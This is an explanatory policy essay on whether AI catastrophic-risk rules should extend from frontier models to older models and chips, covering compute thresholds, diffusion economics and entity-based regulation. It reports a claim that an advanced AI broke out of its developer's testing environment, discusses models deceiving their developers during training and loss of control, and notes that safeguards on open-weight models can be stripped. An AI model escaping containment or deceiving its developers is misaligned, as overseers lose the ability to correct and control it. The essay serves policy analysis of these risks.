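# Should AI Governance Cover Older Models and Chips as Well as the Frontier?

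## What counts as frontier and as trailing edge, and where today's rules draw the line

AI governance is the laws, standards and company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since about 2023, much of it has concerned the risk of catastrophe, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into a power grid, or escaping its developer's control. Governments have aimed most of these rules at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models or the fastest AI chips at a given time. Models and chips clearly behind the frontier form the trailing edge. They usually cost less, and far more people have them.

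People disagree about whether rules against catastrophe should also cover the trailing edge, because regulators watch the newest systems while older ones spread. In 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in the test, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. A model that never refuses may still fail at the task, so these results are evidence more about safeguards than about harm. But Z.ai cannot add safeguards to copies that other people already have.

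### Training, weights and chips

A present-day AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer repeatedly runs the model on huge amounts of text, measures how wrong its predictions are, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Running the finished model is called inference. Training a leading model takes a warehouse of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Inference happens each time someone asks a question, and a single good computer can do it for a smaller model.

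Control over a model depends on who holds its weights. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can refuse requests, ban users, fix a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights, as with an open-weight model, anyone can run, alter and share the model.

Lawmakers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would need about twelve days to perform 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law. Real training runs use chips at well below full speed, so a month is a more realistic guess.

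A chip can be old because newer generations have overtaken it or because it is made with an older manufacturing process. Nvidia has released faster AI chips since the H100, so the H100 is no longer at the frontier, even though it is made with an advanced process. Manufacturing processes are called nodes and are labelled in nanometres, though the number is now a trade name rather than a measurement. A smaller node fits more transistors into the same area. Chips at 28 nanometres and above count as mature-node, and they are used in cars, washing machines and weapons. A newly made motor controller may well be a mature-node chip.

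### Two kinds of target

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner separates two goals that arguments about AI rules tend to confuse. A frontier target is defined relative to the best systems of the day. Toner's example is tracking how fast the field is moving towards artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as able as a person across the board. A government can do that by following only the few largest and most expensive systems. A fixed-capability target concerns one specific ability, no matter who has it or when. Her example is the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, which matters in every model that has it, not just the first.

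The two goals diverge because the price of training the very best model has risen steadily, while the price of matching any given level of performance falls fast once someone has reached it. Toner reckons that a gaming chip in a laptop can often handle a task only a couple of years after it needed a world-class computing cluster. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first track a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

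The same logic applies to hardware. Toner argues that export controls on chips can't stop someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but are a much more realistic way to limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier training run may take.

"Trailing edge" and "frontier" are therefore both relative terms. A common definition of frontier AI covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), by the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, adopts that wording, as does the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which notes that it makes the frontier a moving benchmark. Because the definition compares models with today's best, a model can stop meeting it without becoming less capable. OpenAI's GPT-4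 met it in 2023 but does not come close now. Even GPT-5.5, one of the two yardsticks for GLM-5.2, had a successor by late June 2026, when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6.

### Where current laws fall

Most laws on catastrophic AI risk use training compute as a stand-in for danger. Caputo gives three reasons this appealed to lawmakers. Regulators can estimate a run's compute before the model exists. Researchers have found regular relationships, called "scaling laws", between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. And only large, rich companies can afford the biggest runs, so they do the paperwork and users don't. But newer "reasoning" models gain much of their ability at inference, by working through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and training compute doesn't measure this. Caputo wrote when bigger training runs seemed to be bringing smaller gains,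 which later models have not borne out, but the point about inference still holds.

The European Union's AI Act has two tiers, and the upper one is for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes it has once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In principle, this could cover a modest trailing-edge model that a great many people use. A developer can argue against upper-tier placement if its model is above the compute threshold but weaker than the most advanced models.

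The lower tier covers all general-purpose models and carries lighter duties, such as documentation. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate language, images or video. The compute figure is up from 10^22 in a draft and is a hundredth of the upper tier's. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that may have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

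Europe's rules also cover older models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-source models are exempt from certain duties, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, someone who modifies an existing model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that.

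California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at ten times Europe's upper one. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the law's text, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties, chiefly to publish a safety framework and follow it, fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These are disclosure duties, and SB 53 does not forbid anyone to release a model. In its findings, the Legislature says it aims to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledges that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. For now, SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents that involve weaker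 models.

New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's SB 53 but is now close to it. The version the governor signed in December 2025 also covered distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* puts the trigger at $5 million of compute. That clause would have let the law cover abilities passed from a frontier model to a cheaper one. Amendments in March 2026 removed it, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test as SB 53, with an exemption for university research. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois and a draft federal bill use the same definition, according to Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal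 Definition Should Too*.

### The voluntary framework of June 2026

US federal policy calls for measuring ability directly. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, tells agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

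The order does not exempt open-weight models, but the framework that officials wrote to carry it out reportedly did. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cited three people familiar with the plan who said the vetting would not apply to such models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models") that the framework applies to closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability, and that officials might review open-weight models later if those make a leap in ability. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS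 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot check these reports. The exemption is best treated as a report about August 2026, not as settled policy.

### Rules that ignore a model's power

Many laws apply to AI without any compute threshold. The clearest case is laws on sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people. A threshold would be pointless here because people can make these images with small models on home computers. The EU has added two prohibitions to the AI Act, one on AI systems designed to make realistic intimate imagery and one on those designed to make child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones.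 The US law depends on what a person does and the EU prohibitions depend on what a system is designed for, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

Ordinary criminal law also applies regardless of a model's age, so someone who breaks into a computer using a 2023 model is as guilty as someone who uses one released this month. The June executive order tells the Attorney General to prioritise existing statutes on computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers. Such rules punish or deter people, but they usually take effect after the harm, which may be tolerable for fraud but is much less so for a pandemic.

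### What happens to a line when the frontier moves

As the frontier advances past a fixed threshold, a rule written for frontier models gradually comes to cover the trailing edge too, even if no one decided that it should. When the Biden administration first used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, in a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked, no model on the market had crossed it. Maldonado reports that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and that Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

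A fixed compute threshold is a poor way to track dangerous abilities, because the compute needed to reach a given ability falls as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed for it by two-thirds each year (a rate chosen only for illustration). After one year, a developer can reach the same ability with about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the California and New York threshold. After three years, the figure is about 7.4 × 10^24, which is under the European threshold too. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of large models, many of them harmless, while missing smaller models that have the dangerous ability.

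Raising the threshold as models advance keeps the number of covered models small. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the purpose is to keep singling out the most advanced models. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which summarises an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to a change. The official text still set the threshold at 10^25 in late July. California requires a yearly review from 2027, but it produces only recommendations,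 which the Legislature would have to act on.

Raising a threshold also releases models that it used to cover. If the Commission raised its line to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would lose the presumption of systemic risk, even though its weights and abilities were unchanged and it might have more users than ever. The reported "state-of-the-art" test in the White House framework would have the same effect on hacking ability, because a model could drop out of review when a newer model surpassed it. That is the right result if the rules are meant to cover only the frontier, but the wrong one if they are meant to cover every model above a fixed level of capability.

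Maldonado wants Congress to require a definition that is based on risky capabilities and covers only a relatively small number of models. A definition can meet both conditions only while few models have those capabilities. Once many do, a regulator has to choose one. A fixed capability threshold would keep every model that meets it in scope, but someone would have to test each new release, large or small, and the list of covered models would only grow.

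### Three positions

Some people accept that the line moves and would concentrate on the frontier, because they think new dangers appear there first and a handful of companies is manageable to regulate. Others want governments to restrict models and chips behind the frontier too, since a model that can help make a pathogen does not become safer with age, and large numbers of older chips may do what a few new ones can. Toner and like-minded writers expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever governments do, and would use the time before they spread, the "adaptation buffer", to prepare society's defences. Toner applies that argument only to misuse by people, not to AI systems that escape human control.

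Much of the disagreement between these camps is about facts. Frontier rules give society substantial time to prepare if weaker models trail the best by years, but very little if the gap is a few months. The camps also disagree about whether criminals actually use old and open models or prefer the newest closed ones, and whether using weaker models or chips in large numbers can make up for their limits. They dispute how quickly hospitals, utilities and vaccine makers can prepare, and whether any government can enforce limits on software and chips that millions of people already own without intruding on all of them.

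## The case for concentrating on the frontier

The case for regulating only frontier models rests on two claims, that new dangers appear first in the best models and that few companies can afford to build them. If both are true, a government can learn of each new danger by watching those few companies, without adding paperwork for everyone else. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, made a similar argument in July 2026, when six members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on catastrophic AI risk. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Franklin as saying that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and reports his view that it spares startups.

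### Why the biggest spenders meet new dangers first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make the most careful argument for the claim about new dangers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, they use a simple economic model to examine what happens to leaders and followers when training gets cheaper for everybody.

Pilz and colleagues split the path from money to a trained model into two steps. A developer invests *i* dollars and gets a compute budget of *b* operations, so *b = f_h(i)*, where *f_h* stands for how much computing a dollar buys. The developer then uses those operations to train a model with performance *p*, so *p = f_a(b)*, where *f_a* stands for how good the training methods are. They call the combined relationship, *p = f_a(f_h(i))*, compute efficiency. It improves when chips get cheaper and when researchers find better methods. Computing power per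 dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better methods halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training a program to 93% accuracy on that task cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Performance here means a direct measurement, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as fixing a bug in a program. Performance tends to rise smoothly with investment, while a capability may appear rather suddenly once performance passes some level.

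As compute efficiency improves, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. This is the access effect. A given budget also buys higher performance each year, so well-funded developers benefit too. This is the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a smaller firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. Suppose a dangerous ability, X, appears above a level of performance that nobody can reach at first. As training gets cheaper, the leading company reaches that level. By the time the smaller firm does, the leader may have reached a worse ability, Y. Eventually the individual can train a model with X. Pilz and colleagues conclude that "dangerous capabilities first appear in models trained by large compute investors".

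### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that cost $100 million to train. Suppose also that the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year, while the leading developer keeps spending $100 million on each new model.

| Years after the capability appears | Cost of matching it | What the leader's $100 million buys, in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1× |
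| 1 | $33 million | 3× |
| 2 | $11 million | 9× |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 27× |
| 4 | $1.2 million | 81× |

Effective compute means computation adjusted for better methods, so 81× effective compute would have cost 81 times as much in year 0. The model is not 81 times as capable, because each further increase in compute tends to bring a smaller improvement.

Both starting figures are assumptions. The $100 million is a round number, close to the highest reported cost of GPT-4. The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI, which estimated, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, that the compute needed for a given level of performance had shrunk by a factor of about three a year. That estimate covers only better methods in the main phase of training, not cheaper chips or later refinements to the model. If computing per dollar also doubles every two years, matching the capability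 after four years costs about $310,000 instead of $1.2 million.

By the same arithmetic, if the cost of reaching a given capability level falls threefold each year, a developer that always spends a tenth as much as the leader stays about 2.1 years behind, and one that always spends a hundredth as much stays about 4.2 years behind. The model appeals to the frontier camp largely because policymakers could do a great deal with two years' notice of every new danger.

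Real followers can be much closer. GLM-5.2, for example, trailed the American leaders by a few months. The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements in method, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption in turn. The first two assumptions probably understate the leaders' advantage. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 three years later, and it published much less about how it built GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2 in 2019.

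Dropping the third assumption works against the leaders. A company that publishes its weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, gives others the model's full capability at once, and so does a company whose weights are stolen. Distillation also narrows the gap. Epoch AI judges that it mostly affects access, since copying a strong model makes catching up cheaper but does little to improve the best models.

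Leaders also lose their advantage where a task has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader offers almost no benefit. Some dangerous abilities may have ceilings too. Once a model can explain a known laboratory procedure well enough for a novice to follow it, a more capable model may add little, and the risk then depends mainly on how many people have one that is good enough.

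Biology also provides an exception to the claim that the biggest models become dangerous first. Pilz and colleagues point out that DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. That is also a thousandth of the Commission's lower threshold for general-purpose models. They think specialised tools like AlphaFold could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons, and a regulator who watches only the largest training runs would miss them.

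### Few companies, visible inputs

The largest training runs are hard to hide. Caputo describes the years of ever-larger runs as relatively transparent, predictable and centralised, because developers needed huge quantities of chips and electricity, which regulators could track. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that the companies operating the computing facilities may be able to verify how much computing power a developer used, so regulators need not rely on the developer's own figures.

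Governments can also use access to chips as an incentive to cooperate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting the newest AI chips to companies that accept oversight. Its compute threshold would rise over time, which fits a policy aimed at the frontier.

The number of companies involved depends on how broadly the frontier is defined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly includes models that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A year is a fairly generous margin, and GLM-5.2 would probably fall within it. A government could therefore restrict the strongest open-weight models and still be regulating only the frontier.

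Few firms are affected, but the cost to each can be large. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a new model approved. In a passage that the blogger Willison (2026) quotes, Ball says developers have only a few months after release to earn back what they spent, because the model then becomes "sub-frontier" and competitors push prices down. Ball was about to join OpenAI, so he had a stake in the issue. But his point about timing is serious, because a one-month delay would take up a large part of those few months.

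Enforcement also needs expert staff. Ball wants government-certified private auditors to check developers. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports an objection from the company's founder, Paul Roetzer. He estimates that the United States has at most about 500 top AI researchers and asks who would audit the laboratories instead of working in them. This shortage probably favours a narrow rule, because if there are hardly enough auditors for ten companies, there are not enough for several hundred.

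### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace), accept that rules should concentrate on the frontier, but think lawmakers should focus on large developers and rely less on rules about particular models or uses. For example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

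Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's training compute is getting harder to define. For example, it is unclear whether to count work repeated after a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or the compute that one model uses to write practice material for another. States could answer these questions differently, so identically worded laws might cover a model in one state but not in another. Companies would also have a reason to keep their models just under the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

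A rule about the properties of large models would not cover risks that do not come from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that this is safer than running a single large one.

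Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company, because it keeps changing its models and users keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, which works because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's mistakes can make a sound financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank.

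The comparison works much better for closed models than for open-weight ones, because company-based rules can affect an open-weight model before its release but hardly at all afterwards. These rules would also fail to cover a developer that spends less than the spending threshold, however capable its model.

A large company could try to escape a test based on spending by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* objects that tests of company size can catch large firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. A test based on spending to develop general-purpose AI mostly avoids this problem, because a supermarket chain that buys a chatbot is not developing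 one.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, combined the two approaches. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, a company became a frontier developer when it started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties then grew with the amount it and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those weaker systems. A similar scheme for smaller developers could work while there were few of them. After that, governments might have to control who may possess or use a powerful model, which they think would seriously threaten personal liberty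 and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

### Whether loss of control is a frontier matter

The case for concentrating on the frontier is strongest for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's tendency to deceive people would probably arise during training, when only the developer could notice it. Customers could not be expected to detect it and might be deceived themselves. If a law applied only to models with known dangerous tendencies, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Covering developers regardless of what they find avoids this problem.

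Toner leaves this risk out of her case for adaptation because people have a lot of experience with the misuse of new tools but none with building machines more capable than themselves. Congress had a recent example in mind when it took up the FRONTIER Act. In the July announcement, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

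Loss of control is therefore likely to arise first at the frontier, but the risk may not stay there. Pilz and colleagues consider a developer that correctly judges a new model uncontrollable and decides not to use it. As training gets cheaper, other developers become able to build such a model, and only one of them has to use it for control to be lost. A careful leader may also slow down to work on safety, which shortens its lead. If models at a certain level of capability can escape control, they will eventually become a problem behind the frontier too, unless researchers learn to make models of that level safe and the developers who follow use those methods.

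### Can stronger models defend against weaker ones?

Many who favour concentrating on the frontier think the leaders' advantage helps protect against misuse. If the best model is always better than the one a criminal has, its owners can find weaknesses and fix them first. Pilz and colleagues suggest security tools built on leading models that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Large companies can also run many more copies of a model at once, which helps defenders even when the attackers' model is nearly as good.

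Software security offers some evidence that concentrating on the frontier works. *The Mythos Boomerang* reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of them. Anthropic had kept the model from the public and shared it with selected partners so that defenders could act before similar abilities spread, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The number of repairs doesn't show how many attacks they prevented, but Mozilla closed 271 holes that a weaker model might have found later.

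Mozilla was well placed to benefit because it writes its own software and can send fixes straight to its users. Defenders in other fields are worse off. A very good protein model may not easily yield a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one, and Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may strongly favour the attacker. The advantage also depends on who is attacking, since a leading company may be years ahead of a lone criminal but only slightly ahead of a hostile government. Some defences also need legal permission, for example to let an AI system act inside a hospital's network or read private messages for signs of manipulation.

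Toner replies that using the next generation of models to block attacks by the last one can work "to some extent in some cases", but she treats it as one part of a programme of preparation and does not see it as a reason to restrict access indefinitely. Much of that preparation, such as stockpiling protective equipment, involves no AI. A reader commented under her post that "automation isn't automatic", meaning that somebody has to put the better model to work, and those who prepared will do so sooner.

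Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, largely agree. They call the adaptation buffer the "critical period" and want leading companies to use it to warn governments and provide defences. Where an ability greatly favours the attacker, they want governments to prepare ways to delay its spread, including tighter control over access to computing power. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which Heim also worked on, argues that controlling which systems developers build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society must learn to limit the harm from abilities that have already spread. The researchers behind the best argument for watching the frontier therefore do not think this is enough on its own.

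Warnings also help only if governments act on them. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, recounts that researchers spent years telling governments that AI models would matter for national security and proposing ways to respond. Legislators did not act quickly enough, and when such models arrived in 2026 the White House improvised, with no specific legal power to block a release and no fixed standard for when to do so. Those warnings were about the frontier, where governments had only a few companies to deal with. Repairing the systems of thousands of water companies and hospitals before a capability spreads would take a government far more work.

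By early December 2026 Congress had three substantial bills to consider: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring a licence before release. All three were still proposals about three years after Pilz, Heim and Brown urged governments to make leading developers share what they know.

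## The case for restricting older models and chips as well

Some people want rules to cover older models and chips as well because an attack does the same harm whether the attacker's tool is new or two years old. In their view, the danger depends on what the tool can do and how many people have it. The think tank CNAS (2026) makes this argument about Chinese AI, and wants Americans to judge the risk by what Chinese systems can do as well as by how far they trail American ones.

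### A formula for expected harm

Most of the argument fits into one multiplication. For any one tool, over one year:

expected harm = actors with access × chance that each attempts an attack × chance that an attempt succeeds × severity of a success

"Actors with access" means people who can use the tool for an attack, which excludes customers whose requests the company would refuse. The numbers below are invented, and severity is measured in deaths.

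| | Actors with access | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, scarce model | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 400 |
| Weaker, common model | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| The same common model, if it helps less | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 100 |

Attacks with the strong model succeed 20 times as often, but people attempt one only every five years, compared with ten a year with the weaker model. The weaker model therefore causes more expected deaths, even though its typical user is much less likely to be a criminal. (Most people who download a model are hobbyists and companies, while those who get past a developer's controls probably include more people with a motive.)

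In the third row the ranking reverses because the weaker model is too unreliable for its wider availability to compensate. The ranking also reverses if the weaker model adds little to what attackers already have. Suppose a determined attacker with textbooks and a search engine would succeed 0.9% of the time anyway. A common model that raises this to 1% adds 100 deaths a year, not 1,000, while the scarce model still adds 382. The case for restricting an old model depends on this added risk, called the marginal risk.

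The frontier also poses the greater risk when it makes a worse kind of attack possible. If the strong model could help design a new disease that kills ten million people, it would account for 400,000 expected deaths a year, and the weaker model would need 400 million holders to match that.

Nobody has good measurements of how often people would attempt an attack or how often they would succeed, and a tenfold error in either can reverse the ranking, as the table shows. The first factor, the number of unsupervised users, is easier to observe and, for a while, to control. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can hold that number at a few hundred, but after it publishes the weights, nobody can bring the number back down.

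### Three ways to keep a capability scarce

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known plan for keeping that number low. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They want the great powers to deter one another from reckless AI projects and compete economically, while all keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They call this last part nonproliferation, after the treaties on nuclear weapons.

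They propose three measures, each of which blocks a different route to a dangerous model. Compute security means that governments track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from moving them, so that a terrorist group cannot assemble its own computing cluster. Information security means that developers protect their model weights from theft, including by their own employees. Safeguards make a model refuse harmful requests from people who use it through the company's own service.

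Two of their proposals apply directly to the trailing edge. One is for governments to verify that owners decommission obsolete chips. Today an owner can simply sell them. Verification makes sense even for hardware that nobody at the frontier wants if the concern is a fixed level of capability. If training methods improve threefold each year, as assumed earlier, then after three years a thousand chips can train a model that would have taken 27,000 of the same chips at the start. A data centre may well be replacing its chips by then, and they would be more useful to a second-hand buyer for training that model than they were when new.

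The other proposal is a red line against publishing the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills. This red line is also set at a fixed level of capability, so a small company that reached that level three years after the leaders would have to keep its weights private too.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can delete its own copy or publish a safer version, but everyone who downloaded the original can keep using it, and an attacker has no reason to switch. If the licence forbids misuse, the developer can sue people who break it, but only if it can identify them.

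*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes GPT-4chan, a model trained on racist hate speech that people downloaded nearly 1,500 times before the website hosting it took it down. The removal stopped further downloads from that site but did not affect the copies people already had. Users also retrain models, merge them with others or build them into products under different names, and after a few such steps even an honest user may not know where a model came from.

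Because a release can't be undone, wrongly allowing a dangerous model is also a worse mistake than wrongly delaying a harmless one. If a government delays a harmless model, researchers and companies lose some months of use, but the developer can still publish it later. A delay can therefore make sense even when a model is probably safe. If there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous and three months of testing would settle the question, waiting gives up three months of benefits to remove a 5% chance of permanent harm. This argument justifies a delay only while testing still produces useful information, so it can't support a ban that continues after the tests are finished.

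### How a model improves after its release

Another weakness of tests before release is that they measure a model with the tools available at the time, and later users may get much more out of the same weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, sort these improvements into three main kinds. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and the others at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

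Inference gain comes from letting a model compute for longer on each question, for example by writing out more reasoning or by making many attempts and choosing among them. With one such method, which repeatedly combines a model's draft answers into better ones, a Qwen model with only four billion weights performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text per answer. The extra computation costs money on every question, which is much less of a burden for an attacker who needs a single good answer than for a company with millions of customers.

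Systems gain comes from the software around the model. Programmers can connect the model to a web browser or a code debugger, break a large task into steps, or have several copies check one another's work. Google's Big Sleep, a language model with tools of this kind, was the first such system to find a "zero-day", a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. Building such a system takes skill, but once somebody publishes the method, other people can copy it for almost nothing. Goemans and colleagues point out that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system of this kind around Anthropic's Claude Code for hacking.

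Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as classified data on pathogens, a secret list of software flaws or specialised laboratory equipment. An earlier paper by Davidson and colleagues found that specialised data could improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Few people hold such assets, so asset gain mostly concerns governments and matters much less for a model that a million people have downloaded.

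A regulator who clears a model at release has therefore assessed only what people knew how to do with it at the time. A model that could not find serious software flaws in its first year might find them in its second, even though its weights have not changed. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers keep retesting models as new techniques appear and ask what an attacker with a given budget could achieve in a given time.

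But old models can only be improved so far. Longer inference did little for models from before late 2024, because developers had not yet trained them to reason at length. Many of the impressive systems, including Big Sleep, also used models at or near the frontier, so the base model still limits what the software around it can do. Goemans and colleagues accept this but argue that the danger grows even if frontier models remain the most capable, because improvements to older models let more people reach a dangerous level. In the formula, the number of actors and their chance of success both go up.

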